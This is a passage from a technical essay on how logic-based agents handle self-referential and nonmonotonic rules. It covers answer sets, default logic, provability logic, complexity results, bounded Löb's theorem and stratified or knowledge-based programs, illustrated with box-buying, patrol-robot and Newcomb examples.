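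Reasoning with such models is one level harder in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of computational problems, than reasoning with answer sets. *On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets* (Amendola, Dodaro and colleagues, 2017) tested several algorithms for finding them on 157 problem instances from solver competitions. Within the time limit, the best algorithms found semi-stable models for 78 instances and semi-equilibrium models for 18.

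The agent may also adopt an irrelevant belief to disable a rule. Suppose one rule is that Joe, an adult, shaves himself if he is not a woman and does not shave himself. In one semi-equilibrium model, the agent believes that Joe shaves himself. In another, it believes that Joe is a woman, although no rule could yield this. The agent can exclude the second model by evaluating the program in layers and settling first whether Joe is a woman. *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources* (2019) notes that this "split" version restores a modularity that answer sets have and semi-equilibrium models lack.

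A designer still has to decide whether the agent acts on what it merely believes. Under the two rules about the box, the agent believes that "buy" is true and "full" is false, so if it acts on its beliefs, it buys a box it considers empty. If the seller counts only derived conclusions, the box is full and the agent gains $2. If the seller also counts beliefs, the agent loses $1.

### Unprovable actions and random answers

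In the provability logic GL, the self-defeating rule has a solution in which the agent acts but Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove that it will. A seller who fills the box if and only if PA does not prove that the agent buys it will therefore fill the box, and the agent will buy it and gain $2.

This assumes that the agent has a provability oracle and that the seller knows only what PA proves. If the seller correctly foresaw the action itself, the agent would have to buy if and only if it did not buy, which is impossible.

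*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead allows random answers. Given a program M and a number r, the oracle answers "yes" if the probability that M outputs 1 is above r and "no" if it is below r, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Programs can consult the oracle about programs that consult the same oracle, including themselves.

Consider a program that asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the program would always output 1. The only solution is a probability of exactly one half, with the oracle answering "yes" half the time. Probabilities allow this solution because they have intermediate values, which true and false lack. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that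 some oracle can answer all such questions consistently at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves this using a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists also use to prove that games have equilibria.

The oracle makes the agent's choice about the box consistent but not profitable. Suppose the seller asks the oracle whether the agent buys with a probability above one half, and fills the box if the answer is "no". If the box is full with probability f, buying it yields 3f − 1 dollars on average.

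- If f is above 1/3, the agent always buys, so the oracle answers "yes" and the box is always empty.
- If f is below 1/3, the agent never buys, so the box is always full.
- At f = 1/3 the agent is indifferent. It buys exactly half the time, and the oracle answers "no" to the seller a third of the time.

On average the agent gains nothing, the same as if it never bought the box.

The construction assumes that separate calls to the oracle are independent. A seller who could see the agent's random draws could leave the box empty exactly when the agent is about to buy, or withhold the money from any agent that randomizes. No program can compute such an oracle, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that one is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its estimates so that they approach the correct values, although it can never determine how close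 they are.

### What a designer can do

The simplest safeguard is a fallback action outside the logic. If the solver finds no answer set, the agent stops, asks for help or declines the offer. The fallback should not depend on any of the failed rules. Declining the box yields $0. Buying it as a fallback yields $2 if the seller reads only the solver's conclusions, but loses $1 if the seller also knows the fallback. But with any such fallback, one faulty rule about a box makes the agent discard everything it would otherwise have concluded about the doors.

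The designer can keep those conclusions by isolating the fault. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) does this for conflicting results of noisy statistical tests. In effect, each suspect item gets a switch. A minimal unsatisfiable set is a group of switches that cannot all be on together, although any smaller selection from the group can. A minimal correction set is a group of switches that restores an answer set when they are allowed to be off, where no smaller selection from the group would be enough.

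Suppose the patrol robot with the odd cycle also has the rule buy ← not buy. There are now two minimal unsatisfiable sets, one containing only the buying rule and the other containing the three patrol rules. To restore an answer set, the designer has to drop the buying rule and any one of the patrol rules. The program then concludes "wait", "search" or "alarm", depending on which patrol rule is dropped, so someone who knows the building has to choose. Rules that correctly describe the world should not get a switch that lets the solver turn them off. If only the policy "buy ← full" has a switch, the solver turns off that policy and concludes that the box is full and the agent does not buy it.

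The fault can also lie in missing or incorrect facts. Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, studies which facts to add or remove to settle a question that well-founded semantics leaves undecided. In one example, the rules are q ← not q and q ← a, b. Adding only a or only b leaves q undecided, but adding both makes it true. Deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, even for a fixed program with a single rule.

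Before the agent runs, a stricter designer can use a fast check to reject any rule set whose dependency graph has an odd cycle. Facts have no conditions, so they add no arrows to the graph, and a program that passes will still have an answer set whatever facts the agent learns later. This assumes that the program has no constraints and that the new facts introduce no new individuals, which would create new instances of general rules. But the check also rejects programs whose odd cycles are harmless.

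Passing the check guarantees that the agent has a belief set, but not that its beliefs are true. If the designer leaves out the rule about the seller and writes only "buy ← not empty", there is no cycle, and the only answer set is {buy}. The seller reads this conclusion and leaves the box empty, and the agent pays $1 for it.

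## What it costs to establish that something is not derivable

An agent that falls back on a default action when it has no acceptable belief set must first establish that none exists. It faces a smaller version of this task whenever a rule has a condition ¬Lp, because it must then show that p is not derivable. To show that p is derivable, the agent only has to find and check one finite derivation, but to show that it isn't, the agent has to rule out every possible derivation. This is quick for the simplest rules. For propositional logic, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and for first-order logic, no method works in every case.

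### Guessing and checking

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true. The certificate is an assignment that does so.

A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time with an oracle that answers NP problems in one step. The standard example is to decide, for a propositional formula whose variables are divided into two groups, whether the first group can be given truth values that make the formula true whatever values the second group takes.

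A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. The table below covers finite propositional theories. Its answer-set results come from Eiter and Gottlob (1995), in *On the Computational Cost of Disjunctive Logic Programming*, and those on extensions and expansions from Thomas and Vollmer (2010), in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) gives both results on GL. (PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP and Σ₂ᵖ.)

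| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program, with one atom per head, have an answer set? | NP-complete |
| Does a program with disjunctive heads have an answer set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a default theory have an extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a theory in Moore's logic have an expansion? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the well-founded model of an ordinary program? | polynomial time |
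| Is a formula a theorem of GL? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a formula without sentence letters a theorem of GL? | polynomial time |

A skeptical agent asks whether a sentence belongs to every belief set. For this question, coNP replaces NP and Π₂ᵖ replaces Σ₂ᵖ. Each new class contains the problems of the old one with the "yes" and "no" answers exchanged, so a short certificate shows that the sentence is missing from some belief set.

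The complexity classes follow from how the agent tests a guess. For an ordinary program, it guesses a set of atoms, forms the reduct and checks whether the reduct's least model equals the guess. The least model is fast to compute because the reduct contains no "not", so an answer set is its own certificate. The agent may still have to try a great many of the 2ⁿ guesses before it finds an answer set.

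In default logic, the agent guesses which defaults it uses, and checking that guess is itself hard. The agent has to find out whether its conclusions yield each prerequisite and the negation of each justification. Each of these is a question of classical derivability and requires a call to the oracle. For a fixed set of premises, it is easier to certify that p is not derivable than that it is, because one assignment that makes the premises true and p false is enough. But the agent has to get both kinds of answer right, and the premises are part of its guess.

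Eiter and Gottlob trace the difficulty of disjunctive programs to two independent sources. There may be exponentially many candidates, and to accept one, the agent must rule out every smaller model of its reduct. Their proof shows how the two combine. Suppose you choose some switches x, the world sets other switches y, and you want to know whether some choice of yours succeeds whatever the world does. The program uses v for "x is off", z for "y is off" and w for "success":

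- x or v, for each of your switches
- y or z, for each of the world's switches
- w ← (any combination of settings that counts as success)
- y ← w and z ← w, for each of the world's switches
- w ← not w

The last line forces w into every answer set, and w brings in y and z for all the world's switches. Such a set is minimal only if w follows under every setting of those switches. An answer set therefore exists exactly when you have a choice that succeeds however the world's switches are set. The program uses "not" only in the self-defeating rule.

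Thomas and Vollmer call the corresponding proof for Moore's logic surprisingly simple. It uses the self-supporting rule. The premises are Lx ↔ x for each of your switches x, which lets the agent settle x either way, and Lψ, where ψ means that you succeed. Only the agent's choices support ψ, so an expansion exists only if ψ follows from those choices for every setting of y.

The well-founded construction avoids the guess. For an ordinary program, each step computes a least model, and the cautious and generous estimates only move towards each other. The agent therefore finishes after at most about as many rounds as there are atoms.

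### Which restrictions help

Thomas and Vollmer classify theories by the connectives that may occur in them. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a belief set exists:

| Connectives allowed | Reiter's extensions | Moore's expansions |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| not | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| and, or | always exactly one | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| or | always exactly one | NP-complete |
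| and | always exactly one | polynomial time |

Without negation, Reiter's agent never has to establish that something is not derivable. A world in which every atom is true satisfies all the facts, conclusions and justifications at once, so no default is blocked, but the agent's reasoning becomes monotonic. Restoring a single negation in front of each justification makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete again for theories with "and" and "or".

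Removing "not" from the language helps Moore's agent much less, because formulas with L can still express conditions on what the agent does not believe. The rule ¬Lp → q is equivalent to Lp ∨ q, so a designer can write the pair ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p using only "or" and L. With n such pairs on separate atoms, the agent has 2ⁿ expansions to search.

Even when a theory with "and" and "or" has exactly one extension, deciding whether that extension contains a given sentence is coNP-complete.

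### Modal agents without sentence letters

*On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013) reports that deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas with a single sentence letter. The programs that choose actions by proof fall under the easier case of formulas with no sentence letters, because solving their equations eliminates the letters.

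This case takes little computation because a formula □A can change its value only once, from true to false, as we go up the levels described in the section on provability logic. If no boxed formula changes between two neighboring levels, nothing changes at any higher level. For programs with m different boxed formulas, we therefore need to work out at most m + 1 levels. Modal UDT with 10 actions and 20 outcomes checks 200 conditionals, so 201 levels are enough if the universe adds no boxed formulas of its own.

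An agent could do this calculation instead of consulting an oracle. But someone would first have to translate its surroundings into GL, and the calculation covers only what follows from that translation.

### Why first-order defaults are worse

Everything so far concerned finite propositional theories, for which an algorithm can in principle try every guess. First-order logic adds "for all" and "there is", and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide which of its sentences are logically true. The problem is still semi-decidable, because an agent that lists all proofs will eventually find a proof of any logical truth. If a sentence is not logically true, the search may go on forever.

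Default reasoning lacks even this one-sided guarantee. Consider a theory with no facts and the single default ": β / c", where β is a first-order sentence and c is a new atom. Its extension contains c exactly if ¬β is not a logical truth. If a procedure could eventually confirm every conclusion of this kind, we could run it alongside a search for a proof of ¬β, and one of the two would always succeed. We could then decide for every β whether ¬β is a logical truth, which is impossible.

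The conclusion c depends on a consistency check, and a successful check may have no finite certificate. One can show that β is consistent by describing a world in which it is true, but some consistent sentences are true only in infinite worlds. Showing that a sentence is unprovable in Peano arithmetic (PA) raises the same difficulty.

Answer-set programmers usually avoid the problem by allowing only finitely many individuals and replacing each general rule with its instances. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues point out in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* that the number of instances can be exponential in the size of the program. They therefore distinguish the computation needed when the rules change from that needed when the facts change. If a robot's rules stay the same while it gathers new facts, the number of instances grows only polynomially with the number of individuals.

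### Stopping after N steps

A real agent may simply stop searching after N steps and count whatever it has not derived as not derivable. Suppose a robot damages a locked door if it tries to open it, and has these rules:

- night
- armed ← night
- bolted ← armed
- locked ← bolted
- open ← not locked

With a limit of three steps, the robot derives "night", "armed" and "bolted". It then stops, treats "locked" as not derivable, and opens the door. With one more step, it would have derived "locked" and left the door alone. The program's only answer set contains "locked" and not "open". For any limit N, a designer can lengthen the chain so that the derivation of "locked" takes N + 1 steps.

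More searching does not always bring the robot closer to the right action. For example, we could change the fourth rule to "locked ← bolted, not released" and add a chain of six steps from a smoke reading to the conclusion that the fire system has released the bolts.

| Limit for each search | "released" | "locked" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | not found | not found | opens the door |
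| 4 or 5 steps | not found | derived | leaves it shut |
| 6 steps or more | derived | not derivable | opens the door |

The robot does the right thing at three steps by luck. If it doubles its limit from two to four, it switches from a correct action to a wrong one.

Once the guess has settled every "not" in an ordinary program, a derivation never needs to derive the same atom twice, so a search can safely stop after as many steps as there are atoms. No algorithm can calculate such a limit for proofs in PA, even separately for each sentence. If one could, an agent could decide whether a sentence is provable by checking all proofs up to that length, but provability in PA is undecidable.

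An agent's language can also express the limit on proof length. Write □ₙp for "PA has a proof of p with at most n characters". If ¬□ₙp is true, PA can prove it by listing every text of up to n characters and checking that none is a proof of p. The self-defeating rule then becomes p ↔ ¬□ₙp. Since PA proves only truths, it has no proof of p within the limit, so p is true and the agent acts. Unlike in the unlimited case, PA also proves p, but the proof has more than n characters. An observer who searches longer than the agent can therefore prove what the agent will do without undermining the action.

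### Löb's theorem with a limit

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which is why a limit protects an agent from self-fulfilling proofs only if the limit is low. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "the agent with limit k cooperates", and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem states:

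If PA proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects this overhead to be roughly proportional to the proof's length in practical systems. If so, any f that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough.

The proof follows Löb's but counts characters:

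1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that g and its overhead stay well below f.
2. Construct a statement ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).
3. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Combining it with a proof that this proof exists gives a proof of p(k), which for large k is shorter than f(k).
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. So □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) holds, which is ψ(k) itself.
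5. Steps 3 and 4 form one proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, mostly to write the number down. So ψ(k) has a proof shorter than g(k), and p(k) follows.

For two copies of FairBot that look for proofs of up to k characters, f(k) is k, so the theorem explains why they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch generalizes the result to pairs of different programs, provided each extends its search far enough when its opponent's code is longer.

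The theorem also applies to the five-and-ten agent, whose code guarantees that it takes five if it finds a proof that it will. With a low search limit it finds no proof and takes ten, and with any limit above k̂ it takes five. The theorem establishes that k̂ exists but does not give its value, so a designer cannot use it to tell which limits are safe. A limited search that misses the self-fulfilling proof gives the same answer as a grounded logic, but a faster computer with a higher limit can reverse that answer.

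Searching for a proof up to a threshold of k characters may take very long, because the number of texts of up to that length grows exponentially with k and an agent that finds no proof has had to rule out all of them. Whether a proof of at most k characters exists is a problem in NP, with the proof as the certificate. The absence of such a proof is generally harder to certify.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

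Completeness results compare problems with one another and do not establish how long any of them takes. If P equals NP, which is still open, then every problem in NP and Σ₂ᵖ has a polynomial-time algorithm. To get more specific lower bounds, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for n variables and some constant c > 0.

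In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, and the company formalized the result in the proof assistant Lean.

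The entries in the complexity tables still hold because they rest on translations between problems, but several lower bounds for answer sets lost their support with the failure of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Advanced Tools and Methods for Treewidth-Based Problem Solving* (2022) states these bounds in terms of a program's treewidth k, which is low if the graph of connections between its atoms resembles a tree. Assuming ETH, deciding whether an arbitrary program has an answer set takes time doubly exponential in k, and for programs without disjunction the exponent is at least proportional to k log k. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, so these bounds may still be correct, but they need a new proof.

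The new algorithm does not automatically make answer sets easier to find, either. It covers SAT with clauses of a fixed length, and Fortnow explains that it brings nothing new for problems whose translation into 3-SAT needs too many extra variables. A direct translation of answer-set programs does need too many. One way to exclude beliefs that support only each other is to give each of the n atoms a position in Fages's ordering, which takes about log n variables per atom. With n log n variables, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is roughly n √log n · log log n, which is larger than n, so trying all 2ⁿ guesses has the better guarantee.

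## Ordering an agent's conclusions so that none depends on itself

If a designer arranges an agent's rules in layers, the agent has exactly one possible belief set. A rule may depend on the agent not deriving a statement, but only if lower layers have already settled that statement. The agent can therefore work through the layers once, from the bottom up, without guessing. Layers can also protect a decision procedure from spurious proofs, as long as no payoff depends on what the agent derives about its own action.

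### Stratified theories

Gelfond considered theories whose rules conclude an atom or a disjunction of atoms. Such a theory is stratified if we can divide it into layers T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ that meet three conditions:

1. No sentence in T₀ contains L.
2. Constraints occur only in T₀.
3. If a rule in Tₖ concludes p, then p does not occur in any lower layer, and no condition in Tₖ or below applies L to p or to a formula containing p.

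For example, a cleaning robot cleans a room unless it derives that someone is in it:

- T₀: meeting
- T₀: meeting → occupied
- T₁: ¬L occupied → clean

The robot first derives everything that follows from T₀, including "occupied". It then adds L occupied to its premises and tests the condition in T₁, which fails, so it does not conclude "clean". If someone cancels the meeting and we delete the first line, T₀ no longer yields "occupied". The robot adds ¬L occupied instead, and T₁ yields "clean". In both cases the robot determines whether "occupied" follows from T₀ before it tests the condition, and nothing it derives later can change the answer.

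Now suppose that whenever the robot cleans, a person has to come in and move the chairs. With this new rule, clean → occupied, the theory can no longer be divided into layers. The rule in T₁ requires the robot to settle "occupied" before "clean", but the new rule requires it to settle "clean" no later than "occupied". Without the meeting, this theory has no expansion.

None of the three test rules is stratified. The rules Lp → p and ¬Lp → p both test the atom they conclude, and in the two-way pair, each atom would have to be in a lower layer than the other. Stratification therefore excludes more than a ban on odd cycles does.

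In 1987 Gelfond proved that every consistent stratified theory has exactly one expansion. The proof relies on higher layers adding no information about the atoms below them. Any assignment of truth values that satisfies the lower layers can be extended to satisfy the next layer by setting every atom in the conclusions of its rules to true. The next layer therefore rules out nothing that the lower layers allow. All expansions must then agree about the atoms of T₀, hence about the conditions in T₁, and so on upwards. A constraint in T₁ would break this argument because it has no conclusion to make true.

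Gelfond compared the restriction to programmers' habit of keeping to standard data structures such as stacks and trees. He expected the restriction to help designers conceptually and computationally.

### Where the logics agree

Marek and colleagues relaxed the condition on conclusions to let a rule conclude any formula without L, such as ¬q, as long as all the conclusions are consistent with one another. They considered McDermott and Doyle's scheme with modal logics S ranging from the logic with no axioms for L up to KD45 or S4 (which has K, 4 and infallibility). A theory with such layers has exactly one expansion, which is the same for every logic in this range.

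The range includes K45, which gives Moore's expansions, and the logic without axioms, which can represent Reiter's extensions. A designer who keeps to layers therefore doesn't have to decide which of the two treats self-supporting beliefs correctly. S5 is outside the range because it makes the scheme monotonic.

Denecker and colleagues use a broader criterion, requiring only that the well-founded result leave nothing undecided. When a theory meets it, four semantics coincide: Reiter's, the well-founded one, and the ultimate version of each. For instance, if we add the fact p to the two-way pair, the theory is still not stratified, but the well-founded agent believes p and does not derive q. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on its facts, whereas a designer can check for layers by looking at the rules alone.

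Moore's logic is not among the four, because Lp → p has a complete well-founded result but two expansions. Denecker and colleagues also concede that many default theories used in practice fail their criterion, usually because two defaults conflict and neither has priority, as in the Nixon example.

### Ordering by time

For an agent that acts over time, the order of events can replace the layers. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) studies knowledge-based programs, whose steps have the form "if I know that φ, do a". A run is one complete course of events the program can produce. The agent knows φ if φ holds at every point, in any run, where it would observe and remember the same things as it does now.

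This definition is circular, as van der Meyden explains in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, because the runs determine what the agent knows, which in turn determines the runs. The solution is again to guess and check. We guess an ordinary program, one without tests for knowledge, and evaluate the knowledge-based program's tests over the ordinary program's runs. The ordinary program implements the knowledge-based one if the tests prescribe exactly the actions it takes.

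In the simplest examples, an agent has a bit that starts at 0, and it can see only the bit:

- **No implementation:** "If I know that the bit will never be 1, set it to 1." An agent that never sets the bit knows this and should set it. An agent that is going to set the bit does not know it and should not.
- **Two implementations:** "If I know that the bit will be 1 at some point, set it to 1." The agent can set the bit immediately or never.

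A less artificial example is a robot on a track that starts at position 0. In each round, the environment either moves it one step forward or leaves it where it is. Its sensor may be off by one position. The robot's goal is to stop at position 2, 3 or 4, and its program is "if I know that I am in this region, halt". It remembers only the current sensor reading.

One implementation halts only when the sensor reads 3, which guarantees that the robot is in the region. The robot may pass through the region without getting this reading, and then it never halts. Another implementation halts at readings of 3, 4 or 5. At position 4 the sensor always gives one of these readings, so the robot never gets past 4, and a reading of 5 can only mean position 4. The robot can rely on a reading of 5 because it halts at that reading.

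If the robot also has a clock, only the better implementation remains. At time 3 the robot cannot be beyond position 3, so a reading of 4 means that it is at position 3 and must halt.

In the muddy children puzzle, several children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. Each child follows the program "if I know whether I am muddy, say yes; otherwise say no". This program has exactly one implementation from the start, in which a child who sees k muddy foreheads says no to the first k questions and yes to the next.

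Fagin and colleagues prove that a program has exactly one implementation under three conditions:

- No test refers to other times, as "the bit will be 1" does.
- Whenever an agent does not know φ, there is a counterexample no later than the present moment.
- If there is a requirement on whole runs, such as that every message eventually arrives, the agents can still meet it however a run has begun.

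The second condition always holds if every agent can tell the time. We can then build the runs one moment at a time, because everything that can happen up to time m determines what the agents know at m, which determines what they do next. The robot without a clock fails this condition. If it halts only at 3, a reading of 4 at time 3 leaves it uncertain because it could get the same reading at position 5. It cannot reach position 5 before time 5, so what it knows at time 3 depends on what can happen later.

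*Reasoning About Knowledge* gives sufficient conditions. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, restate a necessary and sufficient condition for a program to have at most one solution, which is that its tests depend only on the past in all its solutions. They also point out that engineers of embedded systems face the same problem. A program in the language Esterel can emit a signal if that signal is absent, which is the self-defeating rule, or emit it if it is present, which is the self-supporting rule. The syntax of the language Lustre rules out all such cycles, much as stratification does. Esterel accepts a cycle if an analysis can determine which signals must occur and which cannot, working step by step much as the well-founded construction does.

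The guarantee also helps automate the search for implementations. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) presents a tool that finds them for programs whose tests do not refer to time, in settings where each such program has exactly one implementation.

### Predicting with the action left open

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) shows how tests about the future go wrong in a decision procedure, even though the procedure seems to need them because it chooses actions for their results. In the paper's example, a sender wants a receiver to have a bit, and every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. The sender sends the message ten times if it repeats it until an acknowledgment arrives, but only five times if it stops once it knows that the receiver has the bit.

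The sender needs to send the bit only once, so one might write the program "if I know that the bit will arrive, do nothing; otherwise send it". This program has no implementation. If the sender is about to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should do nothing. If it never sends the bit, it knows that the bit will not arrive, so it should send it.

Testing whether "if I do nothing now, the bit will arrive" is true does not help either, as long as "if" is the ordinary logical conditional. A sender that is about to send the bit knows that "I do nothing now" is false. This makes the conditional trivially true, as in a spurious proof, so by this test the sender should not send the bit.

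Halpern and Moses instead evaluate the conditional over all possible runs, including those that the program never generates. Of the runs in which it does nothing now, the sender considers those most like the actual run. With this change, it sends the bit exactly once.

We can apply the same idea to the five-and-ten problem with two layers. The lower layer predicts what each action would pay, and the upper layer acts. Let five′ and ten′ stand for the actions as possibilities, and "five" and "ten" for what the agent actually does. The lower layer contains:

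- five′ or ten′, but not both
- five′ → I get 5
- ten′ → I get 10
- I do not get two different amounts

For each action, the upper layer looks for a value that the lower layer proves the action would yield. The agent then takes the action with the highest proven value.

| Sentence | Does it follow from the lower layer? |
|---|---|
| five′ → I get 5 | yes |
| five′ → I get 10 | no |
| ten′ → I get 10 | yes |
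| ten′ → I get 0 | no |

The agent compares 5 with 10 and takes ten. The last sentence in the table, the conclusion of the spurious proof, does not follow from the four premises, because all four are true in the world where ten′ holds and the agent gets 10. To prove it, the lower layer would have to refute ten′. Löb's theorem does not help to refute it, because no premise connects five′ or ten′ with the agent's program. The agent concludes "ten" in the upper layer, and this conclusion never becomes a premise of the lower one, so the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

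The original program, which takes five if it derives P and otherwise takes ten, also works if P is about five′ and ten′. P then does not follow from the lower layer, so the agent takes ten. Because this theory is stratified, Moore's agent also has only this belief set. Before, it had one for each action.

### When the layers cannot be separated

This solution works if payoffs depend on what the agent does. It can fail if they depend on what the agent derives about its own action. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's reasoning and puts $1,000,000 in the second box exactly if the agent derives that it takes only that box:

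full ↔ L one-box

To compare the payoffs, the agent has to settle "full" before "one-box". The predictor's rule requires the opposite order, so the conclusions cannot be divided into layers.

If the designer leaves the contents of the box open as well, the causal argument applies again, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the designer instead replaces L one-box with one-box′, so that the contents follow the open action, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The replacement is correct for this predictor because the agent does whatever it concludes. But no argument within the lower layer can justify the replacement without referring to the upper layer, so the designer has to know it is correct.

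No such replacement is available if the payoff depends on the prediction itself. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent does not derive that it is full. An accurate lower layer would then have to contain the self-defeating rule ¬L full → full. Leaving the action open does not help, because the action does not occur in the rule. If the designer omits the rule, the agent never derives that the box is full, so the predictor fills it.

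Such cases may be rare, but loops are easy to overlook. Fagin and colleagues call their two programs about the bit "somewhat contrived" and report that programs like these do not come up in common applications. Fagin, Halpern and Moses (1997) add in *Knowledge-based programs* that their condition for a unique result covers many of the programs in the literature. However, the robot on the track is a fairly natural case, and Halpern and Moses recall that their faulty program for the sender was in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* for several months before they noticed the problem.

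A stronger counter-reply is that agents that model one another can produce such loops without any unusual predictor. Two FairBots, for example, read each other's code and then choose at the same time. Each cooperates if it derives that the other does, so each action would have to be in a lower layer than the other. The muddy children also reason about each other, but they create no loop because each of their answers depends only on earlier answers.

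A designer can impose an order by having one program choose without considering what the other will do. If that program defects, the FairBot in the upper layer predicts this and defects too, so each gets 1. If it cooperates, the FairBot also cooperates and each gets 2, but the first program will also cooperate with opponents that always defect.
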